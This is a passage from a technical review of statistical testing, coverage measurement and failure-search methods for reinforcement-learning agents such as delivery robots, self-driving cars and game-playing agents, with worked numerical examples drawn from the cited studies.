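Choosing between two policies usually takes more tests than bounding the failure rate of one, because chance affects both sets of results. Suppose one policy crashes once in 10,000 episodes and another once in 20,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence, a tester needs about 370,000 episodes of each. If the second policy's crash rate is only 10% lower than the first's, the tester needs about 12 million episodes of each.

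Robot laboratories run far fewer trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the usual number at 10 to 60 hardware trials per setting, because someone has to reset the scene after each one. They also warn against the common practice of adding trials and rerunning a standard fixed-size statistical test when the first result is unclear, because each repeat is another chance to find a difference that does not exist.

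Snyder and colleagues instead designed a sequential test, which lets the tester check the results after every pair of trials while keeping the risk of a false claim below a chosen limit. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. Their robots had learned by imitation, but the test works for any policy with pass-or-fail results. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to graded scores, such as how much of a task the robot completed. On existing evaluation data, the extended method needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests.

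Such savings are valuable when policies differ in everyday performance but help less with rare failures. If both policies complete the task perfectly in 50 out of 50 trials, their graded scores are identical, and either could still have a failure rate of 5%.

### Tests that are not independent

The calculations so far assume independent tests, but failures often come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022) describe several causes in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. A system may enter a region of difficult inputs and stay there for a while, or one failure may corrupt its memory and make the next more likely. A self-driving car may also make a series of mistakes when conditions change suddenly.

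Repeating similar tests has a comparable effect. Suppose a tester runs 2,000 episodes, 20 in each of 100 building layouts, and the layout alone determines whether the robot fails. The tester then has only 100 independent results, so if none of them is a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.0% instead of 0.15%.

Salako and Zhao use a model with two numbers: the overall probability x that a run fails, and the probability λ that a run fails if the previous one did. The runs are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is larger. Suppose x is 1 in 1,000. With independent runs, the chance of 2,000 passes in a row is about 14%. If λ is 0.9, so that failures come in streaks averaging ten runs, the chance rises to 82%. When failures cluster this strongly, a long series of passes is weak evidence of a low failure rate.

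### Starting from earlier evidence

One reply to RAND's calculation is that testers rarely start from complete ignorance. They may have simulation results, formal checks of a backup braking system, or records of similar vehicles. Bayesian methods express this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it after each test. However, a prior chosen for convenience can make the system look safer than the evidence justifies.

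*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) addresses this danger with conservative Bayesian inference, extending the method of *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the car meets a particular engineering goal. The method then uses the prior that gives the least confidence in the final safety claim, out of all the priors that fit these beliefs.

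In their example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the claim is that the car is at least as safe as they are. For a car with no deaths on record, the most pessimistic prior puts its death rate either exactly at the goal or right at the human level. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal, the odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence in the claim. Multiplying the odds by that factor of 2.1 takes 69 million miles without a death. With 10% prior confidence, the factor is 171, which takes 476 million miles. By the same formula, 50% prior confidence requires 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure, and 95% requires none.

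The reduction in testing therefore comes entirely from the evidence behind the prior. Before any road testing, someone has to justify 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a relatively simple safety system without machine learning could support such confidence, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The argument is much harder to make for a vehicle whose safety depends on a neural network alone. The method also never supports a claim stronger than the engineering goal, however many miles the car drives without a failure, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower failure rates.

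With 90% prior confidence, a single death also raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion under Zhao and colleagues' formula. After a death, the pessimistic prior assumes that a good car has a death rate of 1 in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest they consider possible, so the death is strong evidence that the car is a bad one.

Another difficulty is that developers often retrain a policy during testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that the test evidence for a reliability claim come from the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues count the old version's miles towards the new version's evidence, but only to the extent that the assessor is confident the new version is no less safe. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs no further testing if the assessor is certain it is no less safe.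 At 99% confidence it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% another 170 million. For a learned policy, even 99% may be hard to justify, because retraining can change its behaviour in states that appear in neither the training data nor the tests.

Doubts about independence also weaken the Bayesian argument. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who starts out 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and who wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor also allows some chance that failures cluster, confidence in the claim first rises and then falls as the system passes more tests without a failure. Eventually, the most likely explanation for so many passes is that the tests are all alike or too easy. A few isolated failures can therefore eventually leave the assessor more confident than a perfect record would, because they show that the tests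 can detect a failure and that one failure does not always lead to another.

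## How can coverage of rarely visited states be measured?

Coverage is the share of a specified set of states or situations that the tests have reached. A long series of passes is weak evidence if the tests are all alike, and a coverage measure can help show whether they are. To compute one, testers must decide which set to cover and when two states count as the same. These decisions can change the result from nearly 100% to nearly zero, even when the tests stay the same.

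### Choosing the set and merging states

For the delivery robot, the set to be covered could be all the starting situations a tester can arrange, such as each combination of position, battery charge and number of people in the corridor. It could also be all the states the robot could enter afterwards. Testing every starting situation does not guarantee that the robot will enter every state. A tester could start the robot from every part of the corridor and never see it at the top of the stairs, because its policy avoids that spot.

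The set of states to cover may also include some that no policy could survive. For example, no policy can save a car that starts too fast on ice, and nobody knows in advance exactly where the limit lies. In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) train policies to stay safe from as many starting conditions as possible, and they use coverage to mean the conditions a policy can keep safe. In a simulator without randomness, one safe run proves that a condition is survivable, but a crash may only mean that the policy was poor. They therefore estimate the set of survivable conditions during training.

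Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a related rule and count a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completes the same task. This excludes impossible tests, but also any weakness that the two policies share.

Testers have to group similar states into cells because a robot that measures its position to the millimetre almost never returns to exactly the same state. If the cells are one metre wide, a robot 1 cm from the edge of the stairs can be in the same cell as a robot 90 cm away. Grouping assumes that the policy acts equally well throughout a cell, which the tests are partly meant to establish. A coarse grouping would have counted the losing positions in the "gift" attack on KataGo as already tested, because they look so much like harmless ones.

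### Counting cells

The simplest measure is the share of cells that the tests reached in a grid made by dividing each state variable's range into bins. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) computed this share with 5, 10 and 100 bins per variable. In CARLA, a driving simulator, its tests of a car trained by reinforcement learning reached 8.0% of the cells with 5 bins, 3.4% with 10, and about 0.01% with 100.

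The share of cells covered also shrinks rapidly as variables are added, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. With 20 variables and 10 bins each, there are 10²⁰ cells, and a billion tests that each reached 100 new cells would cover one cell in a billion. Many of the uncovered cells may be impossible to reach, so the tester cannot tell how many of them matter.

One remedy is to compress the states first and count only cells that are known to occur. In *Deep Cruiser*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) did this for a speech-recognition network that was not trained by reinforcement learning. They reduced its 2,048 internal values to three, divided the resulting space into a grid, and counted only the cells that a fifth of the training data had reached. Coverage still depended on how fine the grid was. The same 100 recordings covered 26.1% of these cells with 10 intervals per axis and 5.5%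 with 100. The method also leaves out the states that matter most here, those the training data never reached. Tests that reach them add nothing to the score, so Du and colleagues defined a separate measure for cells just outside the counted set.

Testers can also count distinct states instead of calculating a percentage. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a deliberately varied collection of tests with the 2,500 top-ranked ones. In the video game Space Invaders, the varied collection reached about 30.7 unique observations per test and the top-ranked tests about 2.3. In Breakout, the top-ranked tests reached slightly more than the varied collection. Such a count shows which collection is more varied, but not how many states remain unvisited.

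### Counting combinations

Testers can keep the number of cells manageable by covering small combinations of variables. Suppose each situation is described by 10 parameters, such as lighting and floor wetness, with 5 values each. There are about 9.8 million complete situations but only 1,125 pairs of values (45 pairs of parameters with 25 combinations each). Each test covers 45 of these pairs, and 50 well-chosen tests can cover them all. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao et al., 2025) describes a similar measure for reinforcement learning, which counts the values of state variables singly, in pairs or in larger groups.

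Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three conditions at once. The same 10 parameters have 15,000 three-way combinations, and 50 tests can cover at most 6,000 of them. If the robot slips only on a wet floor in dim light with a heavy parcel, the tester could report 100% pairwise coverage and still have at least a 60% chance of never having tried that combination.

### Distance to the nearest test

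Coverage can also be measured by distance, without using cells. The tester computes how far each point in the set is from the nearest test and reports the largest distance. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) gives an example with tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The point furthest from its nearest test is 1, at a distance of 0.3. After a test there, the furthest point is 0.5, at a distance of 0.2. Adding a test at 0.5 reduces the largest distance to 0.15.

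With many variables, finding the furthest point exactly is intractable, so Lin and colleagues choose the value of one variable at a time. The result also depends on how the evaluator weighs different units, such as a metre of position against a tenth of the battery charge, because this choice can change which test is nearest.

Even spacing works well when failures fill a region wider than the gaps between tests. Lin and colleagues found such block-shaped regions in some agents, but they also found isolated, point-shaped failures, which evenly spaced tests can miss.

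A related approach measures how familiar a state is. He et al. use two neural networks, one with fixed random weights and the other trained to copy its output on the states that tests have reached. The copying error tends to be large for unfamiliar states. They score an episode by its mean error over all states, which has the same weakness as average return, because a single unfamiliar state in a 300-step episode adds only 1/300 of its error to the score. The copying network also keeps learning, so testers cannot directly compare a score from the first hour with one from the twelfth.

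### Entropy of the visitation distribution

Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its time over states. With d(s) as the share of time in state s,

H = −Σₛ d(s) ln d(s)

e^H is easier to interpret than the entropy H because it gives the number of equally visited states that would have the same entropy. In its test building, the delivery robot spends 0.01% of its steps at the stairhead, and e^H is 2.232. If the robot spent those steps in the corridor instead and never went to the stairhead, e^H would be 2.230.

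Whether the robot has ever visited the stairhead therefore hardly affects entropy, because each state's term depends on how often the robot visits it. A robot that divided its time equally among the other three states would score 3.0, even though its tests would contain no data about the stairs.

### The largest visitation ratio

A measure from the theory of learning from recorded data compares the tests directly with deployment. For each state, divide the share of time in deployment by the share in the tests, and take the largest result:

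C = maxₛ d_deploy(s) / d_test(s)

If the chance of failure in each state is the same in testing and deployment, each state's contribution to the failure rate grows by a factor of at most C. The failure rate per step in deployment is therefore at most C times the rate in testing. In the customer's building with the slower lift, the robot spends 40% of its steps in the lift, compared with 20% in testing. The lift has the largest ratio, so C is 2. In a building where the robot spends 1% of its steps at the stairhead, C is 100.

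Averages of the ratio are less sensitive to rarely visited states. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), which concerns estimating one policy's return from another policy's data, shows that its coverage coefficient reduces to the mean squared ratio when states are grouped. If the robot spends 69% of its deployment steps in the corridor, 20% in the lift, 10% at the desk and 1% at the stairhead, this mean is 1.98. It would be 1 if deployment matched the tests, so a hundredfold increase in the share of steps at the stairhead only roughly doubles it.

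The largest ratio is infinite if deployment includes a state that the tests never reached. This correctly warns of a gap in the tests, but with fine cells it will nearly always happen. The tester also needs the deployment distribution, which is often unknown. Requiring a limit on the ratio under every possible policy would remove the need to know how the deployed policy behaves, but *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning, notes that this condition is hard to satisfy. In Go, for example, some policy can reach almost any position.

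### Activation of the policy's neurons

Other measures use the outputs of neurons in the policy network. Basic neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, in at least one test. If 150 of a network's 200 neurons do so, coverage is 75%. Finer versions use the range of outputs each neuron produced during training. Some divide this range into sections and count how many the tests reach, while others count outputs outside the range.

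Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates, doesn't require a list of states. However, it can reach 100% after only two tests if one activates half the neurons and the other activates the rest. A crash may still depend on a combination of activations that neither test produced. In a vehicle that combines a neural network with a hand-written braking rule, neuron coverage also doesn't measure whether the rule was tested.

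Few of these measures were designed for agents that act over many steps. Guo and colleagues surveyed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing of neural networks and listed only two works with criteria specific to deep reinforcement learning. One applies neuron coverage across steps and episodes, and the other counts sections of the state and action ranges seen in training.

### Approximate Pseudo-Coverage

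*Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusari, 2020) proposed an early measure of state coverage for deep reinforcement learning, called Approximate Pseudo-Coverage (APC). The program runs a batch of training episodes and stores every state. It then arranges the states on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, which places similar data points close together. It lays a grid over the map and marks every cell that contains a state. Then it empties the store, runs another batch, makes a new map, adjusts the grid and adds the newly marked cells. APC is the number of marked cells divided by the total number of cells.

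Kusari tested it on cart-pole, a standard task in which an agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position, the pole's angle, and the rate at which each is changing. One group of agents trained in the ordinary way. For the other, the program chose starting states either in unexplored areas or close to the starting states with the highest scores so far. Over 50 runs, the second method raised coverage by 19.5% and reward per episode by 42.3% after 1,000 episodes.

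APC measures coverage during training, so it combines the states reached by many successive policies. A cell counts even if only an early policy reached it. The final policy may never visit that cell, in which case its behavior there is untested. APC therefore overstates how well the final policy has been tested.

Fitting a new map for each batch makes the cells inconsistent. Positions on a t-SNE map are meaningful only relative to the other points on the same map, so the same state can appear at the top left in one batch and the bottom right in the next. An agent that repeats its old behaviour can therefore mark new cells, which raises the score. Different states from different batches can also fall into the same cell, which lowers it. Du and colleagues avoided this by fitting their projection once.

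The grid covers only the range of states already seen, so a cart that never leaves the middle of its track could score close to 100%. If it then reached a very different state, the grid might expand to include mostly empty cells, and the score would fall even though the agent had explored more. Kusari called the measure "pseudo" because it has no exact upper limit that would indicate complete coverage.

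The 19.5% gain therefore comes from comparing sets of maps that do not share a common scale. The 42.3% gain in reward is also hard to interpret. The second method started some episodes close to its best-scoring starting states, so part of the gain may come from easier starts.

### Estimating the probability of unseen cells

Most of the measures above describe what the tests reached. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, instead gives the probability that the next episode will be of a kind not yet seen. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 episodes independently at their natural frequency and assigns each to one cell, for example by its combination of floor, time of day and weather. If 12 cells occurred exactly once, the estimate is

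n₁/n = 12/10,000 = 0.12%

This is because an episode drawn at random from the 10,000 can be treated as the next one. It falls into a cell that the other 9,999 missed only if that cell occurred exactly once, which is true of 12 episodes. The standard error is about √(n₁ + 2n₂)/n, where n₂ is the number of cells that occurred exactly twice. If n₂ is also 12, the standard error is 0.06 percentage points, half the estimate.

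The estimate depends on how finely the tester divides situations into cells. Adding lighting and the number of people to the description would split many cells, which might raise the number seen once from 12 to 300 and the estimate to 3%. The estimate would be 100% if no two episodes shared a cell, and zero if all episodes shared one. These estimates can all be correct because each uses a different definition of a new situation.

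Repeating tests can also distort the estimate. If the tester chooses 5,000 situations and runs each one twice, no cell occurs exactly once, so the estimate is zero no matter how many situations remain untested.

The probability of an unseen cell is also different from the probability of a failure. If all 10,000 episodes passed, the bound from the previous section puts the overall failure rate, including failures in unseen cells, below 0.03% with 95% confidence. As long as deployment matches the tests, the Good-Turing estimate adds nothing to that bound.

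It is more useful as a warning about what happens when conditions change. If the cells missing from the tests become 50 times as common in a new building, 6% of episodes will fall into them, and the clean record will no longer limit how often the robot fails there. The test counts cannot show whether this has happened. It would help to limit the visitation ratio. If no cell is more than 10 times as common in deployment as in testing, the unseen cells make up at most about 1.2% of deployment episodes. But the tester would have to justify that limit for cells that have never appeared in the data.

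### Coverage of known failures

A tester who already has a representative set of failures can check how many of them a new method rediscovers. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to compare methods of generating failures, starting from 1,000 failures of each system found by ordinary testing. Each known failure has a neighbourhood that extends to its fifth-nearest neighbour among the other known failures. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated failure. Density is the average number of neighbourhoods that a generated failure falls into, divided by five, so it is high when the generated failures lie where known ones are common.

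Unlike a count of failures, these measures show when a method misses many of the known failures. In a simulated moon landing, a method that searches for the most likely failure produced failures in 91% of its samples but covered only 3% of the known ones. Delecki and colleagues' method produced failures in 67% of its samples and covered 88% of the known ones.

Collecting the 1,000 failures in the reference set took two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core, because the lander failed only about once in 1.8 million runs. A tester who has done this already knows the failure rate to within about 3% and may have little need for a coverage estimate. The set also applies to only one version of the controller, so a retrained policy would need a new set. Delecki and colleagues tested hand-written controllers, but a learned policy with the same failure rate would need as many runs.

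Even a reference set of 1,000 failures can be incomplete. If one kind of failure accounts for 1 in 2,000 failures, the set has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. A method could then reach 100% coverage without ever producing that kind of failure.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

The evidence for neuron coverage is mostly discouraging. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) describes a 2020 experiment by Trujillo and colleagues with two networks trained on MountainCar, in which higher neuron coverage went with lower reward. The suggested explanation is that an agent activates the most neurons when it explores widely, which does not maximise reward. The experiment compared coverage with reward, so it gives only indirect evidence about whether coverage helps find faults.

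More direct tests exist for image classifiers. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found no positive correlation between coverage and robustness on handwritten digits, and only one, below 0.4, on small photographs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reported that retraining on examples that raised coverage was no better than retraining on those that left it unchanged. Methods that followed the network's gradients towards errors also found significantly more failures than methods that tried to raise coverage.

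*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found the opposite, a significant positive correlation between coverage and failed tests in every network it studied, but it measured coverage of pathways that its method had already identified as critical to errors. The result supports covering the parts of a network that testers have reason to suspect, but doesn't establish that covering more neurons finds more faults.

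Code coverage has a similar limitation in ordinary software testing. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many artificially inserted faults each suite detected. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between code coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate, so much of the apparent benefit of coverage came from running more tests.

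State coverage has a more mixed record. A study by He and colleagues compared three programs that search for crashes in five systems. The table gives each program's state coverage, with 5 bins per variable, and the mean number of crashes it found.

| System and how it learned | Coverage: MDPFuzz | Coverage: G-Model | Coverage: CureFuzz | Crashes: MDPFuzz | Crashes: G-Model | Crashes: CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
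| CARLA driving, reinforcement learning | 7.3% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 120 | 158 | 295 |
| CARLA driving, imitation | 6.4% | 6.7% | 7.2% | 86 | 113 | 181 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, labelled examples | 5.3% | 6.7% | 11% | 183 | 138 | 268 |
| Cooperative navigation, reinforcement learning | 0.034% | 0.021% | 0.059% | 52.4 | 185.4 | 85 |
| Two-legged walker, reinforcement learning | 0.065% | 0.011% | 0.42% | 126 | 281 | 658 |

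CureFuzz, the program developed by He and colleagues, had the highest coverage in all five systems and found the most crashes in four, which seems to be good evidence for coverage. But between the other two programs, MDPFuzz and G-Model, the one with lower coverage found more crashes in four of the five systems. This comparison also depends on the grid, because the two programs' order of coverage in the first system reverses with 10 bins.

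In cooperative navigation, G-Model found more than twice as many crashes as CureFuzz with about a third of the coverage. It concentrated on positions near the boundary of the permitted area, where the agents often collided. G-Model's crashes also occupied more distinct grid cells than CureFuzz's, so they were not all copies of one crash.

Kang and colleagues later obtained a different ranking when they tested five such programs, including CureFuzz and a corrected version of MDPFuzz, on reinforcement-learning agents in three simulated tasks. MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three, while SeqDivFuzz, which stops tests that resemble earlier ones, was among the best at finding varied crashes. Random testing did better than many of the specialised programs on simple tasks. However, retraining agents on crashes found by the programs designed for diversity improved robustness the most.

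Lin and colleagues' results are more favourable to well-spread tests. Their method spread its tests more widely than random testing and more than halved the effort needed to find a first failure. But it also prioritised tasks that the designers expected to be difficult, so we cannot attribute the reduction to coverage alone.

Coverage is most likely to help when its categories match the cause of the fault. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, inserted seven defects into a language-model agent and tested it with scenarios that varied by requirement, type of user and kind of situation. With the number of tests fixed, scenarios in which everything went smoothly detected none of the defects, while a mixture of scenarios detected a defect in the agent's orchestration in 5 of 20 random draws. But the tests also detected a defect that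 forced the agent to escalate cases, even though their measured coverage of it was zero because the categories did not describe how it changed the agent's behaviour.

Yadav also shows that an average pass rate can hide failures even when the test scenarios cover them. A defect that affects only b of the N scenarios can lower the mean pass rate by at most b/N. In a collection of 500 scenarios, a defect that makes the agent fail the only two scenarios in a category lowers the overall pass rate by 0.4 percentage points, but it lowers that category's pass rate from 100% to zero. Yadav therefore recommends scoring each category separately and publishing coverage with the results.

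## How can testers find the rare situations in which an agent fails?

Testers can find rare failures faster by searching for them than by waiting for them. Some methods start the agent in a difficult state, and others disturb it while it runs. Nearly all need a simulator, but they differ in what else the tester must be able to control and observe.

### Starting the agent close to danger

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Tappler and colleagues (2022) tested agents trained by reinforcement learning to play the video game Super Mario Bros. Before testing any agent, they ran a depth-first search through a level. The search tries an action, then another from the resulting state, and so on. When Mario dies, it goes back to the last state with an untried action, and it continues until it completes the level.

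Some states on the successful route have a side branch in which everything the program tried ended in death, so it had to backtrack. Tappler and colleagues call these states boundary states. A player can still survive from a boundary state, but one wrong action may make death certain.

Each basic test replays the recorded actions up to a boundary state and then gives the agent control for 40 steps. The agent fails if Mario dies. Basic tests never start inside a branch that no agent could survive. Other tests start slightly before or after the boundary, or try different combinations of actions just before it.

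The tester must be able to restart the game, choose the actions and see whether Mario has died or finished, but does not need access to the agent's network. The search program must also recognise states it has already visited, so that it does not loop.

If an action can have several outcomes, the program has to repeat it. Seeing an outcome of probability p with confidence c takes log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) repetitions, which is 22 for p = 0.1 and c = 90%. At the same confidence, seeing an outcome that occurs once in 10,000 tries takes about 23,000 repetitions of each action in each state. The method therefore works best when danger depends more on the player's actions than on chance.

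All the agents failed some tests, even after 80,000 training episodes. The agent with the most available actions died in about 38% of the basic tests, compared with about 10% for an agent that could only run and jump to the right. The agent with the most actions failed least often at the early boundary states, which it had explored most. Tests that started slightly off the boundary also found failures at two places where the basic tests had found none.

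Agents with higher rewards usually died less often. Across all agents, training stages and types of test, the correlation between mean reward and failure frequency was −0.7. But among the agents trained for only 20,000 episodes, the safest one had the lowest reward.

The 38% failure rate comes from states that a search program selected, so it does not measure how often the agent would die in ordinary play. The search also follows a single route through the level, so it can miss dangers elsewhere.

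Testers can also use unfamiliar states to show people how an agent behaves. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues argue that even well-chosen recordings from training may reveal little about behaviour in new conditions. They guided agents into more varied states and showed people what happened next. On one of two tasks, this helped people judge the agents better than other methods did.

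### Genetic search and fuzzing

A genetic algorithm combines and alters promising candidates over several generations. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) describes STARLA, a program that uses a genetic algorithm with whole episodes as the candidates.

STARLA starts with randomly generated episodes and scores each one on its reward, its probability of a fault as predicted by a separate classifier, and the agent's certainty. The certainty score measures how strongly the agent preferred its chosen actions to the next best ones. An episode is promising if its reward is low, its predicted fault probability is high or the agent's certainty is low.

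To make new candidates, the program cuts a promising episode in two and joins each part to part of another episode. It cuts the episodes at two states, one from each, where the agent's value for each action is nearly the same, since the agent then treats the two states as the same. It also alters individual states, for example by tilting the pole in cart-pole, and lets the agent continue from there.

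A joined episode may be one the agent would never produce, so STARLA replays the final candidates. If the agent chooses a different action during the replay, STARLA shows it the recorded state instead of the actual one. If the action still differs, STARLA discards the episode. Some of the failures it counts therefore depend on a small error in what the agent observes. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this by noting that real sensors are imperfect.

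The tester must be able to set the simulator's state, read the agent's action values and obtain episodes from its training. The table compares STARLA with random testing on cart-pole and on a version of Mountain Car in which the car must not cross the left edge.

| Task and budget | Episodes run | Faulty episodes, STARLA | Faulty episodes, random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, initial random episodes free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
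| Cart-pole, initial random episodes counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car, initial random episodes free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car, initial random episodes counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

STARLA found 11% to 32% more faults. However, the agents failed in about 33% of random episodes in cart-pole and 13% in Mountain Car, so the experiment provides little evidence about finding rare failures.

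Fuzzing is a related technique from software testing. A fuzzer typically makes a small change to a starting situation, runs the agent, and keeps the new situation for further changes if the result looks promising. The tester must control the starting situation and usually also needs to observe the agent's states and rewards. Kang and colleagues ran five fuzzers and random testing for 12 hours each on agents that failed 1.1% to 7.2% of random tests. The table shows the number of distinct crashes, with the share of tests that produced one in brackets.

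| Method | Mountain Car | Two-legged walker | CARLA driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |

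The best method depends on whether time or the number of tests is limited. On the walker, each QDFuzz test was three times as likely as a random test to produce a crash. Random testing still found more crashes in 12 hours, because it ran more than three times as many tests. If someone had to reset a real robot after every test, QDFuzz would probably be better.

A high crash count can also include many similar crashes. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found more crashes than random testing, but they fell into only two groups of similar behaviour, compared with about six for random testing. The fuzzers also found crashes from almost entirely different starting situations. If each had found most of the failures, their lists would have overlapped much more.

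MDPFuzz originally favoured situations that led to unfamiliar states. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) repeated the original experiments and recommended against this preference. Kang and colleagues therefore tested an updated version of MDPFuzz.

### When reward gives no clue

Many fuzzers treat a falling reward as a sign that failure is near. Lin and colleagues show that this does not always work with a well-trained agent. In their version of cart-pole, every successful episode scores 500, so testers cannot use the reward to tell which successes were close to failure. Their agent failed 226 times in 100,000 random tests. Random testing needed 492 tests on average to find a first failure, while the fuzzer MDPFuzz needed 2,341.

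In Mountain Car, slower successes score lower, so the fuzzer can use the score to guide its search. MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests, compared with 2,177 for random testing, but this count excludes 2,000 passing runs that the fuzzer received beforehand. A tester who had to carry out those runs too would need almost as many runs as random testing.

Lin and colleagues' own method spaces its tests widely and does not use the reward or the agent's states. For each variable, the tester specifies the value that should make the task hardest, such as the highest starting speed in cart-pole, and the program tries these values early. The method found its first failure after an average of 63 tests in cart-pole and 444 in Mountain Car. Its success depends partly on how well the tester judges difficulty, and an agent can pass a hard test but fail an easier one. Because the tests are widely spaced, the method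 also has some chance of finding failures on easier tests.

### Selecting critical states

Another way to choose starting states is to look for those where the agent's next action matters most. Many reinforcement-learning agents estimate an action value, written Q(s, a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes a common definition, in which a state is critical if

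maxₐ Q(s, a) − meanₐ Q(s, a) > t

The tester chooses the threshold t. Suppose the delivery robot at the stairhead has estimated values of 30 for reversing, 29 for turning, 28 for waiting and −170 for rolling forward. The mean is −20.75, so the gap between the highest value and the mean is 50.75. In the corridor, values of 30, 29, 29 and 28 give a gap of 1. With a threshold of 10, the tester would select the stairhead and ignore the corridor.

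To use this method, testers need a collection of states and the agent's action values for them. To run new tests, they also need a way to start the agent in the selected states. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) notes that testers don't need to know how the policy works internally. Its examples include a critical state in which the agent chooses the wrong action.

The definition misses some dangerous states. If a collision is imminent, all actions may have similarly low values, so the gap between them is small. The definition can also select too many states. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car on a straight, empty road. The state seems safe, but it counts as critical because a sudden turn would send the car into a wall.

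Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how critical a state is by the variance of its action values. They suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it. An empty road, where a sudden turn would cause a crash, would then not count as critical if the agent never turns suddenly. But if an agent always takes the same wrong action in some state, the weighted variance there is zero, and a tester using this measure would miss the failure.

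The most serious problem is that the agent estimates the values itself, and its estimates are least reliable in states where it has little data. Suppose the robot has rarely visited the stairhead and wrongly estimates the value of rolling forward as 31. The gap falls to 1.5, so the stairhead is no longer on the list of critical states, and the robot rolls down the stairs. KataGo made a similar error when it estimated its chance of winning at above 99% shortly before losing a ring of stones.

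Errors in the agent's value estimates can also make harmless states look critical. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) acknowledges these false detections and suggests using the uncertainty of the estimates to decide how many states to treat as critical. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* instead proposes learning from people's judgements of which states are critical. This avoids relying on the agent's estimates, but people can only judge the situations they are shown.

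### Disturbing the agent during an episode

Starting from a dangerous state may not be enough to find a failure if the failure also requires an unlikely series of events. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, call this multiplicative rarity. Suppose 1 in 1,000 situations is dangerous, and the agent fails in 1 in 1,000 runs from those situations. Ordinary testing needs about a million runs per failure, and a tester who knows which situations are dangerous and starts every run from one of them still needs about 1,000.

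One solution is to make unlikely events more common during the run as well. Khandait and colleagues give each combination of situation and run a score S, and multiply its probability by exp(βS), where β controls how strongly the score matters. After rescaling the probabilities to sum to one, the chance of failure is

P(failure) × (mean of exp(βS) over failures) / (mean of exp(βS) over all runs)

If the ratio of means is 1,000, a guided search raises the chance of finding a failure from one in a million to one in 1,000. The search helps only if failures tend to score higher than safe runs. If they tend to score lower, it does worse than ordinary testing.

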